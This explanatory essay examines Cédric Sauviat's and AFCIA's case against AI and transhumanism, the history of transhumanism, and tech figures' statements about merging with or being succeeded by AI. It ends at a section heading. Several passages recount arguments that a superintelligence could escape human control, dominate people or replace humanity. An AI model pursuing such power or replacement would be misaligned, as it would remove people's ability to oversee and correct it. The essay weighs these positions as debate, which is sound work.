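# Cédric Sauviat's critique of transhumanism and Silicon Valley techno-optimism

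## Who is Cédric Sauviat, and what are transhumanism and techno-optimism?

Cédric Sauviat is a French engineer and company head who has campaigned against artificial intelligence since the mid-2010s. He and Marie David, also an engineer, wrote *La nouvelle barbarie* ("the new barbarism"), which opposes AI on philosophical grounds. According to the book's sales description, they argue that AI carries a troubling view of life and of the human being. The dispute also involves two other ideas, and a person can hold either without the other. Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Techno-optimism is the belief that faster technological development is the main source of human progress and should meet few restraints.

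Sauviat and David both graduated from the École Polytechnique, one of France's most prestigious state engineering schools. Sauviat runs a business, has spent several years pressing for a debate on the consequences of AI, and speaks about it regularly in the media. David has led several teams working on big data and AI in banking and insurance. The book's claims belong to both of them, although Sauviat has campaigned for longer.

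### An association against AI

The campaign's organisation, the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), filed its statutes on 18 July 2015. Sauviat was its president and David sat on its board when they met two French parliamentarians, de Ganay and Gillot, on 24 November 2016. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("for a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"), de Ganay and Gillot's (2017) report to the office through which the two chambers assess science and technology, quotes the association's demands.

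AFCIA condemned as "illegitimate and dangerous" any research that aims to create organisms with superhuman artificial intelligence. It also held that the only way to avoid "a disastrous future for humanity" was a worldwide legal ban on AI research. The ban is broader than the condemnation, since it would also stop work on speech recognition or tumour detection. To justify it, AFCIA needed a further premise, presumably that ordinary AI research leads to superhuman machines and that no narrower law could prevent this. AFCIA was also blunter than the book's sales copy, which describes Sauviat as campaigning for a debate. The association defined itself as a lobby and wanted a prohibition.

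De Ganay and Gillot found Sauviat's case well constructed but his analyses excessive, even unfounded. They saw the association as a symptom of anxiety, since France was apparently the only country to have such a group. They also listed it among recent events that seemed to show the dangers of AI, along with a fatal crash in a self-driving Tesla and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had turned racist within hours. In a footnote, they note that the association's website uses background images from *Metropolis* and *The Matrix*.

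The rapporteurs don't answer Sauviat until a hundred pages later, and then only weakly, when they discuss "strong AI", a machine with the general intelligence of a human being. They write that it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible, but that nobody can show scientifically when it will come, and that fear of its early arrival is pure fantasy. One of their reasons is that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could neither speak nor tell a cat from a dog. Today's leading systems can do both, so the reassurance is now much less convincing.

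Their policy directly opposed AFCIA's. In the first of their fifteen proposals, they warned against overly strong legal constraints on AI research, and in the last they asked for vigilance about spectacular and alarmist uses of the concept of AI. They concluded that AI is neither a vain quest nor a project to replace man with machines. The office adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017.

Yet the rapporteurs rejected transhumanism. They likened it to a religion, with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil as its main prophet, and considered its hope of abolishing death and suffering close to a denial of human nature. In their view, a country can want better machines without accepting transhumanism. A defender of AFCIA would have to challenge that view.

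### Where transhumanism comes from

Most accounts of the word "transhumanism" begin with Julian Huxley, the British biologist who was the first director of UNESCO and the brother of the novelist Aldous Huxley. He used it in a lecture in 1951 and in print in 1957. *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme*, by the legal historian Cyrille Dounot (2020), quotes the central passage, in which Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself if it wished and that this new belief needed a name. He proposed "transhumanism", meaning "man remaining man, but transcending himself" through new possibilities of human nature. He thought that once enough people professed the belief, the species would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man.

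The comparison is hard to reconcile with the definition. Peking man was *Homo erectus*, and nobody thinks of modern humans as *Homo erectus* remaining himself. Huxley wanted humans to stay the same kind of being while changing as much as one species differs from another, and he did not say how much they could change and still count as "man remaining man".

Present-day transhumanists extend their concern beyond humanity. In a note, Dounot quotes the declaration of Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association, which was co-founded by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its signatories advocate the well-being of all sentient beings, including humans, animals, modified forms of life and any artificial intellects that progress may produce. A critic who suspects transhumanists of indifference to the human species will find more support in this declaration than in Huxley. But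 the declaration doesn't call for machines to take over, and someone can grant moral standing to an artificial mind and still want human beings to go on existing.

The word "transhumanism" predates Huxley's use of it. Dounot, drawing on the historians Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti, credits it to Jean Coutrot, a French engineer who presented a "précis of transhumanism" at a meeting at Pontigny, in Burgundy, in May 1939. (The term had appeared once before, in 1900, in an unrelated sense.) Coutrot believed that human beings had changed over time, could change again, and should direct the process. He argued that people, having transformed their surroundings, could now act on themselves to steer and speed up their evolution "towards superior human types". He thought the sciences of matter had advanced further than the sciences of man, and he wanted to bring the two together to correct this.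 He signed a letter to the Nobel laureate Alexis Carrel with his "transhumanist" sentiments and called the new word indispensable.

Coutrot, like Sauviat and David, graduated from the École Polytechnique. He was a French engineer who set out a programme for the technical improvement of the species decades before Silicon Valley existed, so a critic who treats transhumanism as an American import has the early history wrong. America's part came later, when the Iranian-American futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who wrote as FM-2030, did most to spread the term from the 1970s. It took on its current sense in the 1990s through science fiction and the first academic studies.

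Dounot is hostile to transhumanism. He finds five ideologies in it (progressivism, evolutionism, scientism, technicism and eugenics) and arranges them so that their initials spell PESTE, French for "plague". The documents he cites are more useful than the acronym, and the passages from Huxley and Coutrot don't depend on it.

### Enhancement and replacement

The term "transhumanism" covers two quite different hopes. One is enhancement, which improves human beings who continue to exist, as a drug that slows ageing would. The other is replacement, in which machines or other successors take the place of humans. Software that kept running the world after the last human had died would be an example of replacement, however admirable it was.

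French definitions often don't distinguish between transforming humans and surpassing them. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*, a critical article from the magazine of France's national research centre, defines transhumanism as a movement to "transform or surpass" man to create a post-human or transhuman with superior capacities. The foreword to Besnier (2023), a talk by the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier on whether to speak of transhumanism or posthumanism, describes the range of possibilities more clearly: our successors might be bionic beings with altered genomes or, if we got rid of our bodies, algorithms and other computer programs.

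Some cases are hard to classify as either enhancement or replacement. FM-2030 wanted to "de-animalise" people by swapping their organs for pain-free implants, keeping whatever helped rapid evolution and discarding the rest. Each operation looks like enhancement, but after enough of them it is hard to say whether the same person remains. Transferring a mind into software is even harder to classify. If the program is the same person, the transfer is the most thorough enhancement imaginable, but if it is only a copy, a machine has replaced a human being who believed he would live for ever. The distinction is still useful because an argument against replacement does not automatically count against hearing implants, and a defence of hearing implants does not justify replacement.

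### Techno-optimism

The best-known statement of techno-optimism is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Sauviat and David cannot have been responding to it in *La nouvelle barbarie*, which came out earlier, but it is useful here because Andreessen openly states an attitude that critics usually have to infer.

Andreessen equates growth with progress and argues that it has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and the use of resources has limits, so he sees technology as the only lasting source. He considers free markets the best way to produce technology, and he wants the two together to create material abundance faster. He also argues that because AI could save lives in medicine, on the roads and elsewhere, slowing it down would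 cause deaths. He calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He lists the precautionary principle, sustainability, tech ethics and existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss) among the ideas he considers enemies.

The manifesto's argument about AI focuses on the deaths that could result from delaying medical systems. Releasing such systems too early can also cause deaths, and the manifesto offers no way to compare the two risks. AFCIA made the opposite mistake when it asked for a ban on the whole field without accounting for the benefits, at least in the demands that the rapporteurs quote.

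Andreessen's manifesto is not a transhumanist creed. It discusses prosperity, energy and prices far more than ageing or the body. But it does overlap with transhumanism. Andreessen expects intelligent machines to augment intelligent people, which is the language of enhancement, and his list of patron saints includes Kurzweil, whom the French rapporteurs call a "prophet". The transhumanist Max More made "perpetual progress" the first principle of his own manifesto, by which he meant, among other things, an indefinite lifespan and the removal of political, cultural and biological limits. Everything Andreessen asks for could be achieved without such changes in human beings, even if people still died at eighty.

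### The French quarrel

By 2018 France had its own public debate over transhumanism, which for a while was mostly about embryos. On 14 June of that year the weekly *La Vie* brought together Jacques Testart, a biologist and pioneer of in vitro fertilisation in France, and Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who had founded the health website Doctissimo. Alexandre was by then a well-known commentator on AI. De Ganay and Gillot had met him two weeks before they met Sauviat. Alexandre was also a speaker at their public hearing in January 2017, but Sauviat was not.

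Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) is a bioethics news site's summary of the two men's disagreement, and it gives Testart more space than Alexandre. Testart called transhumanism "an infantile ideology" that uses real advances in technology to revive old myths of the immortal and invincible human. He expected most of its promises to fail and to do damage anyway. He also said eugenics was another word for the same thing. Alexandre did not deny the connection, but he distinguished "negative" eugenics, in which doctors examine an embryo's DNA before deciding whether to implant it, from the "positive" kind, in which they choose the best of several embryos or, some day, rewrite their genes. Testart replied that selecting embryos does both at once, because choosing the best also means discarding the others. That seems right about the procedure, but the purposes can still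 differ, since parents may want to avoid a fatal disease without seeking a cleverer child.

Alexandre's main argument was that others were investing heavily in biotechnology and that a country that held back would fall behind. He complained that Western governments think two weeks ahead, the Chinese government fifty years and the technology giants a thousand. He conceded that science creates as many problems as it solves, but he did not think anyone could stop it. Even if scientific progress is inevitable, that does not make it good, and if rivalry drives it, an agreement among the rivals might slow it. Testart called for something similar, with citizens' conventions under the United Nations setting legally binding worldwide limits. AFCIA had also wanted its prohibition to be worldwide, and the sales description of Sauviat and David's book rejects the idea that AI is an irrevocable "direction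 of history".

Alexandre has since become more worried. In *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, an interview given before France's 2027 presidential election, he says AI should surpass nearly all humans in intelligence that year. He also says the next president will be in office when superintelligence arrives, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. He thinks such a system could govern better than politicians, but that handing it power would be extremely dangerous. He would forbid it to improve itself without supervision or make decisions without human permission. He still wants France to adapt as fast as it can and is far from asking for a ban on research. But he now describes an intelligent species that might become far superior to humanity, a danger close to the one behind AFCIA's demands. De Ganay and Gillot's 2017 report treated those demands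 as a sign of anxiety.

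## How does Sauviat connect AI with the replacement of humanity, and whom does he blame?

Sauviat and David start from the claim that AI carries a philosophy and end with a society in which human beings have no function left. Their book's sales description briefly lists the steps in this argument. They gave most of their reasons before the book came out, when they spoke for AFCIA at the hearing of 24 November 2016. De Ganay and Gillot included an official summary of the hearing in the annexes to their report. The summary attributes every view to the association rather than to either speaker, so it shows what the two engineers defended together.

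At the hearing, AFCIA based its case for a blanket ban on the assumption that all current AI research leads towards superintelligence, "either deliberately or unconsciously". If so, no branch of the field is harmless, and even a tumour detector is part of the same enterprise as superintelligence. The summary of the hearing contains no evidence for this assumption, only a timetable: AI had the intelligence of a mouse in 2016, would reach the human level in 2025 and would be a thousand times more powerful than a human brain by 2030. AFCIA was extrapolating computing power and assumed that intelligence would follow.

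### The argument, applied to a machine that beats doctors

According to the sales description, AI challenges people in medicine, justice and the organisation of work. Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, is a good test of the claim about medicine. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who had reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

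These results don't undermine Sauviat and David's critique, because they accept that machines sometimes surpass people. They object that AI differs from other technologies because it contains a troubling "vision of life and of Man". A stethoscope helps a doctor hear but leaves the judgement to the doctor, whereas MAI-DxO chooses the next question, orders the test and names the disease. The study then scores it against physicians on the same scale. This is what the book means by human–machine equivalence, the idea that a person and a machine are comparable.

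The book then turns to "pensée sans sujet" (thought without a subject), meaning thinking that is nobody's experience or judgement. If only the correct answer counts, it makes no difference whether anyone understood the illness, worried about being wrong or would answer for a mistake. The description concludes that such thought denies subjectivity. AFCIA's argument at the hearing helps explain the phrase. It said that AI systems lack the boundaries that separate one person from another, and that because they can exchange their information, one can regard them all as a single system. A patient can find out which doctor made a diagnosis, but if it came from a network of linked programs, there may be no particular individual to identify.

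AFCIA also expected AI to compete with people for work, threatening doctors and lawyers as well as manual workers and middle managers. It rejected the reassurance that new jobs always replace old ones, because that theory is based on a history in which nothing competed with the human brain. It cited Michael Osborne, Daniel Cohen and Nicolas Colin for the forecast that robots would take 30% to 40% of jobs within twenty years. MAI-DxO's results bear out AFCIA's expectation that expertise wouldn't protect a profession from competition, but they don't show that hospitals will employ fewer doctors, who also examine, treat and comfort people.

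In the hearing, AFCIA predicted that passivity would follow, because people who consider a machine more expert than themselves will give up their own judgement, even though nobody can say why the machine decided as it did. It added that a doctor can always explain a choice, which is too strong, because doctors also recognise illnesses by intuition and find the reasons afterwards. Deference is also often sensible when the gap between machine and doctor is as wide as MAI-DxO's, since a physician who routinely overruled the system on hard cases would harm patients. AFCIA's fear that medicine would lose human expertise and control is more convincing, because after years of sensible deference, a doctor who no longer practises diagnosis may not notice when the machine is wrong.

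The sales description also predicts that AI will destroy human relations and undermine the foundations of democracy. AFCIA argued that someone whose robots and digital assistant provide everything no longer needs other people and loses the sense of reciprocity. It also drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of needs to argue that people want recognition from their peers and that extra leisure cannot replace it. In the example, the doctor loses a way of being useful and the patient loses a relationship. AFCIA's much broader political prediction was a society without work, in which the owners of digital companies and other holders of capital would form a plutocracy. Everyone else would live on a universal minimum income with substitute occupations, and their education would suffer because investing in it would no longer pay. This prediction depends on AI taking most jobs, in most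 fields, faster than new ones appear, which a diagnostic program alone cannot do.

Sauviat and David grant that the new services are efficient and sometimes useful, but object that they mainly enrich the GAFA while dangerously destabilising society. The acronym leaves out Microsoft, though the description also mentions "other giants" of the digital world. A patient who gets the right diagnosis of a rare disease also gains a great deal, and Sauviat and David need to count that gain before they can say who profits most.

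In the last step of his argument, Sauviat denies that any of this is an irrevocable "direction of history". Hospitals could decline to buy the system, and legislators could restrict it. AFCIA's campaign would make no sense without this step, because prohibiting AI would be useless if the outcome were inevitable.

### Does using the machine mean accepting the equivalence?

The argument is weakest where it moves from "a machine can do this task" to "humans and machines are equivalent". A crane lifts more than a docker, but nobody concludes that the two are equivalent. A hospital can install MAI-DxO because it is right more often and still believe that the doctor is a person and the program a tool. A physician can treat its answer like the result of a blood test. Equal or better performance would imply equivalence only if a doctor were nothing more than a producer of diagnoses. The book attributes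 something like this view to AI itself, but people can build or use the system without holding it.

AFCIA came close to holding that humans and machines are equivalent. According to de Ganay and Gillot's summary, the association began by claiming that intelligence is the manifestation of a processor's computing power, whether the processor is a brain or a microprocessor, and that nothing therefore prevents an artificial consciousness from emerging. The two people who made this claim later wrote a book against human–machine equivalence. They may have changed their minds, or they may have adopted the researchers' premise to show where it leads. A later passage gives the second reading some support. It distinguishes "mechanists", who see the brain as a processor, from "spiritualists", who think that something in it escapes calculation. AFCIA maintains that the danger is real even for a spiritualist,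 because a machine could make humanlike choices while being "ontologically different", a different kind of being. If the spiritualists are right, the fear of losing control can still hold, but the claim that nothing prevents an artificial consciousness cannot.

The book's premises allow a reply to the objection about the crane, though this is a reconstruction, and neither the hearing nor the sales description contains it in this form. A hospital can treat doctors and programs as interchangeable without believing they are equivalent. It compares their accuracy and cost and gives the task to the better performer. Each decision is reasonable, but nobody scores the things that set a doctor apart, such as understanding the patient or taking responsibility. After enough of these decisions, those qualities have no influence on who does the work, even if the staff still say that people and machines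 differ.

Two of AFCIA's observations strengthen this reply. It said that for a given task, a robot already costs a company about as much as a worker, so employers have good reason to compare the two. It also said that people can refuse to board a self-driving car but cannot refuse a hidden system, such as one used by an insurer that turns a customer away because an algorithm measured the customer's heartbeat a few days earlier. The advice to use the machine without accepting the equivalence does little to help that customer, who never chose to use it.

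Even so, the reply shows only that institutions may come to act as if the equivalence were true, not that AI contains it. A hospital could require a physician to check and answer for each of the system's diagnoses, and could pay for time spent talking to patients. If such rules worked, the fault would lie in how institutions buy and use AI, and a ban on research would be the wrong remedy. To defend the ban, AFCIA would have to show that competition eventually leads institutions to abandon such rules.

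### From superfluous to replaced

AFCIA had a theory of why such rules would fail, borrowed from Jacques Ellul, the French thinker who described modern technology as a system with its own logic. On AFCIA's account, the search for performance in this system never ends, and it finally excludes people because they are always the less efficient part. Exclusion here could mean either that people lose their work or that they cease to exist. A doctor who loses work to MAI-DxO has been displaced from a task but is still alive, and no number of lost jobs amounts to replacement in the full sense.

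AFCIA said that some roboticists and researchers regard AI as the next stage of natural evolution after man and conclude that we should hurry it along. Drawing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, it called this an unscientific ideology related to the totalitarian ones of the twentieth century. In its summary of Arendt, the Nazis believed they were helping nature towards a superior race, and the Stalinists believed they were helping history towards the rule of the working class. Both explained the past by a law and then demanded that people speed up the process it described. AFCIA also quoted Arendt's view that totalitarian regimes aim to make men superfluous, and called this "exactly the programme" of artificial intelligence.

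The comparison with the Nazis identifies a bad argument that all three creeds share. Even if nature tended towards greater intelligence, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help. AFCIA answers that evolution produced human conscience, and that once moral concern exists, evolution can't settle what people should do. That is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on the comparison. But the comparison fits only people who hold the evolutionary creed. A team that wants to detect more rare diseases doesn't have that aim, and AFCIA can include it only by assuming that every project serves superintelligence, knowingly or not.

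The sales description does not explain "new barbarism", but the hearing also suggests what it might mean. AFCIA held that civilisation depends on people's ability to understand one another, which requires a common human condition. It expected this understanding to fail in a world of ordinary humans, augmented humans and robots. Barbarism would then be the loss of that common ground, new because technical progress had caused it. This reading is an inference from the earlier text, but it fits the book's accusation that AI destroys human relations.

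### Where transhumanism comes in

At the hearing, AFCIA presented transhumanism, which the sales description doesn't mention, mainly as a response to AI. It said transhumanists want to merge man and machine so that the machine won't dominate man. AFCIA called this suicide, because modifying a person's intelligence also modifies their personality. It also thought the plan naive, because a superintelligence attached to a human brain would soon act independently and dominate man anyway.

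AFCIA's charge of suicide is too broad, because it would also apply to education, which changes a person's intelligence and often their personality without ending the person. AFCIA would need to say how large or sudden a change must be before the original person is gone. It makes a stronger second objection when it asks what the human half of the hybrid would still contribute once the other half was a thousand times more powerful. If the human half would contribute nothing, the merger would end up replacing the person it was meant to enhance.

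AFCIA also argued that if only some people had access to augmentation, humanity would lose its unity and racism would gain an "objective" foundation. It opposed on principle only projects that use AI to alter cognitive capacities, and left interventions in human physiology to bioethics committees. A drug against ageing would therefore go to a committee, even though longer life is one of transhumanism's oldest hopes.

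### The people and companies they name

The only parties accused in the sales description of Sauviat and David's book are the GAFA and other digital giants, for assuring the public that AI is "for our good" while collecting most of the profit. At the hearing, AFCIA also criticised Uber for building systems that can destroy a whole profession. It said that technically the company is right, but that it does society no service. Google DeepMind was cited as a firm that keeps its expertise in tuning AI systems hidden. AFCIA wanted to abolish intellectual property in AI algorithms so that such firms would lose their motive to invest. De Ganay and Gillot, who rejected AFCIA's conclusions, agreed that private companies dominated AI research and that most of the leading ones were American.

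AFCIA also blamed governments, which it said were racing to develop AI out of a will to power, as they once had with nuclear weapons. It considered military use the main force behind AI research and singled out DARPA, the American defence research agency, for the large sums it invests.

The two individuals AFCIA criticised are both French academics. According to AFCIA, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who chaired the CNRS ethics committee, had repeatedly told the media that AI poses no particular technological problem. Jean-Michel Besnier, the philosopher of posthumanism, had tried to describe an ethics for a world that humans share with robots. AFCIA called this "pre-Kantian", meaning that Besnier trusted a human brain to imagine how a far superior mind would think.

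AFCIA attributed the wish for machines to replace humanity to "certain" roboticists and researchers, whom de Ganay and Gillot do not name in their summary. It accused these named people and organisations only of profiting, competing, keeping secrets or failing to see the danger. AFCIA can still hold them responsible for replacement because it assumes that research may aim at superintelligence "unconsciously", but no company could ever disprove an unconscious aim. AFCIA even treated one prominent transhumanist as an ally at the hearing, where Nick Bostrom, co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, was the first philosopher it cited to show that serious people feared losing control of AI.

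## Is the drive toward AI inseparable from transhumanism?

AFCIA has not named the researchers it accused of wanting machines to replace humanity, but several prominent developers and funders of AI have said publicly what they expect or want humanity to become. Sauviat did not compile these statements himself, but they are evidence relevant to his thesis.

How much they prove depends on what "inseparable" means. It may mean that AI and transhumanism share their origins (a historical claim), that people build AI because they hold transhumanist aims (a motivational claim), or that building AI commits a person to human–machine equivalence, whatever that person wants (a conceptual claim). Any of these can be true while the others are false. Only the conceptual claim would apply to every branch of AI, as AFCIA's ban did.

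### A common origin in cybernetics

Charles Thibout, a political researcher associated with the French institute IRIS, defended a version of the historical claim before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 15 May 2024. According to the official record (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*, 2024), he traced AI to cybernetics, a 1940s movement whose members wanted a general science of the human mind and hoped to reproduce that mind in a machine. He said the scientific or philosophical origins of both AI and transhumanism lie "in a certain way" in that movement.

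Cybernetics came too late to be the source of all transhumanism. Coutrot's 1939 version predates it and aimed at superior human types rather than thinking machines. Cybernetics is a more plausible source of the hope of transferring a mind into software, which makes sense only if a machine can reproduce a mind. The hope for a drug against ageing doesn't depend on that assumption.

Thibout also traced AI to the American military. Norbert Wiener, the leading figure in cybernetics, worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on a system to predict an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency spent millions of dollars a year on AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere. Thibout called the development of AI inseparable from strong state intervention. An argument from AI's origins would therefore tie it to the military as much as to transhumanism.

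An idea's origin doesn't settle its worth. Chemistry owes much to alchemists who wanted to make gold, and nobody rejects a chemist's results for that reason. A critic can reply that builders' aims shape what they build. *La sommation technologique*, a 2026 French essay on the politics of technology, cites the political scientist Maxime Ouellet for a Marxist version of this reply: technology made under capitalism is already designed for profit and the control of labour, so a new owner can't simply turn it to other ends. The reply is sound, but it concerns the aims people have while they build, and those Ouellet identifies are not transhumanist. To use it, Sauviat's defenders would have to find transhumanist aims in the companies that make AI now.

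### What developers and funders say they want

Such aims are easy to find near the top of the industry. Ray Kurzweil, whom the French rapporteurs call a transhumanist "prophet", works for Google. Its co-founder Larry Page recruited him personally in 2012, according to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile essay on Silicon Valley's hopes by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026). The note introducing Kurzweil's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives his title as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary". In 2005 he predicted that AI would reach human intelligence by 2029 and that our brains would merge with it around 2045, according to PC Gamer. Kurzweil expects to be there himself, so he hopes for enhancement. Torres quotes his warning that people who decline to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

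Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, presented replacement and enhancement as alternatives in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that humans can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He defined merging loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. Torres concludes that Altman's best case is for humanity to be enslaved and then eliminated, but this misreads the essay, because Altman offers the merger as the way to avoid that conflict.

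Altman has also acted on the idea by co-founding Merge Labs, a brain-interface laboratory, in a personal capacity. In January 2026 OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it was backing the laboratory, whose stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Bloomberg put the funding round at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). On 1 May 2026, in a post that Torres quotes, Altman said OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Both statements use the language of enhancement, though in 2017 Altman had considered replacement a real possibility and thought superhuman AI would come unless humanity destroyed itself first.

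Elon Musk's reasoning is similar. In 2018 he said the ultimate goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was a "long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) explains that he saw implants as the best defence against an AI that suddenly overtook humans. He repeated the aim under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* points out that Neuralink's website presents the chip as help for people with unmet medical needs. But the company's president, DJ Seo, wants to implant one in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Here the builder's aim does affect the product, since a firm interested only in treating paralysis would have no reason to operate on healthy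 people.

In October 2026 Musk moved closer to accepting that AI could replace humans. He had long used the image of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence as a warning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now suggested humanity could count it as a success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still stressed the dangers of AI. This outcome would amount to replacement only if no humans remained.

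Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and reward), welcomes a succession more openly. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that it is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
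4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people should be proud of this "great transition". In his view, we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring or be horrified by them. The last step of his argument is doubtful, because the cleverest people don't usually govern and intelligence is only one route to power. Even if every step were right, it wouldn't follow that people should be proud. As AFCIA argued, the direction of evolution can't determine what people should want. But Sutton doesn't fit AFCIA's comparison with totalitarian creeds very well. He wants change to be voluntary, and the successors he envisions for humanity include augmented humans as well as machines.

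Page may have gone further. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". If Musk's account is accurate, this would be the clearest endorsement of replacement by any major figure in the industry, but Musk was a litigant presenting himself as humanity's defender and describing a private conversation from years earlier.

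Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, is a weaker example of someone who wants to replace humanity than his critics suggest. In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at length and said the question contained many others, then answered "Yes" when Douthat asked whether it should survive. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, quotes the exchange and takes it as a sign that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the species. But hesitating doesn't show that Thiel plans to replace humanity, and he went on to say he hoped technology would overcome death, which is a wish for enhancement.

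These statements support a limited claim about motives. Some people who direct or finance AI hold transhumanist aims, and a few have put money into them. Most want to enhance humans, sometimes because they fear that humans will be replaced. Of those quoted first-hand, only Sutton clearly invites people to celebrate a succession that might leave humans behind.

### Money, rivalry and war

Motives other than transhumanism are at least as strong. Thibout told the deputies that those who fund AI, whatever else they want, seek to replace human beings with machines as widely as possible to raise productivity. Machines draw no wages or pensions, and they don't strike or refuse orders. A government at war might prefer them to soldiers, if only to avoid the public's reaction. People can want to replace workers and soldiers for these reasons without holding any theory of human evolution.

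Rivalry between states is an equally old motive for developing AI. Thibout said the United States launched a billion-dollar AI programme in the 1980s because it feared that Japan would automate first and keep the gains. China's July 2017 plan is meant to raise productivity in a country with a low birth rate and to help the state control its people.

In February 2025, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for new data centres in France. *La sommation technologique* notes that most of this was private money. The essay treats the quarrel between Europe and Washington over AI as secondary, since both sides want to digitise everything regardless of the consequences, but it also warns against seeing the technology industry as one ideological bloc. Support for AI can also come from administrative goals that don't require transhumanist beliefs. In an April 2024 speech on putting AI into the French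 administration, the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, used the word "simplification" 24 times.

People who build AI can still find the grander hopes for it strange. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, called the industry's fascination with machines that outdo humans "very religious", according to Fortune (2024). Those who do hold such hopes still need funding. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that OpenAI's founders concluded by 2017 that advanced AI would cost more than a non-profit could raise, so they needed investors who expected a return.

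### Is the talk of superintelligence only marketing?

Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, doubts that the grander statements reveal anything about AI. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), she says talk of superintelligence comes from large companies that have invested so heavily that they can't turn back. She also expected systems based on language models to remain reactive and never produce a plan of action, but AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks. Her point about incentives doesn't depend on that forecast, because a company can exaggerate what a working product can do.

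The French journalist Thibault Prévost makes a related argument about fear. According to the catalogue summary of his book *Les prophètes de l'IA* (Prévost, 2024), AI start-ups sell investors the imminent end of time, with a machine so intelligent that it could save or destroy us. In Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights*, the publisher adds that Silicon Valley's "techno-oligarchs" play messiah to keep people in awe and to keep control of AI, which Prévost thinks can't end the world but does threaten civil society and freedom. An investor who believes that one company controls humanity's fate will pay more for a share of it, and a government that believes the same may leave control with the few people who claim to understand the danger.

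If Prévost is right, AFCIA repeated the AI industry's most flattering forecasts and so helped advertise the industry it wanted to prohibit. But marketing can't explain everything. Altman published his essay five years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when the company had far less to sell. A brain-interface laboratory is also an expensive way to feign belief. People can both believe a prophecy and profit from it, and the statements above don't show which matters more to the speakers.

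### A bank and a laboratory

Some AI projects would continue even if nobody involved were a transhumanist. A bank that buys software to detect fraud, for example, compares the price with what it loses to stolen cards. AFCIA could answer that the bank's money may help fund a company's pursuit of superintelligence. That would be a reason to look at the bank's supplier, but it wouldn't give the bank a transhumanist aim.

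A laboratory that seeks superintelligence is harder to judge. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. On that account, the founders acted partly to oppose a man who would accept digital life replacing humans. Without transhumanists on either side of that argument, OpenAI might have started later or not at all. Today it would probably continue without them, because it has customers, competitors and investors. It defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which describes a product for employers. Merge Labs, by contrast, might well lose its backers if there were no transhumanists.

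The test can show that AI research doesn't need transhumanism, but not that transhumanists have had no influence on it. If profit and transhumanism were each enough to keep a laboratory going, it would continue without either one, even though both were real motives.

The result should also worry Sauviat's opponents, because a laboratory that would pursue superintelligence for profit alone could bring about the replacement of humanity even if none of its employees wanted it. Competition is a more ordinary explanation than the "unconscious" aim AFCIA suspected, and people can check it. This explanation also makes transhumanism much less important to the argument.

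### Does building AI commit anyone to the equivalence?

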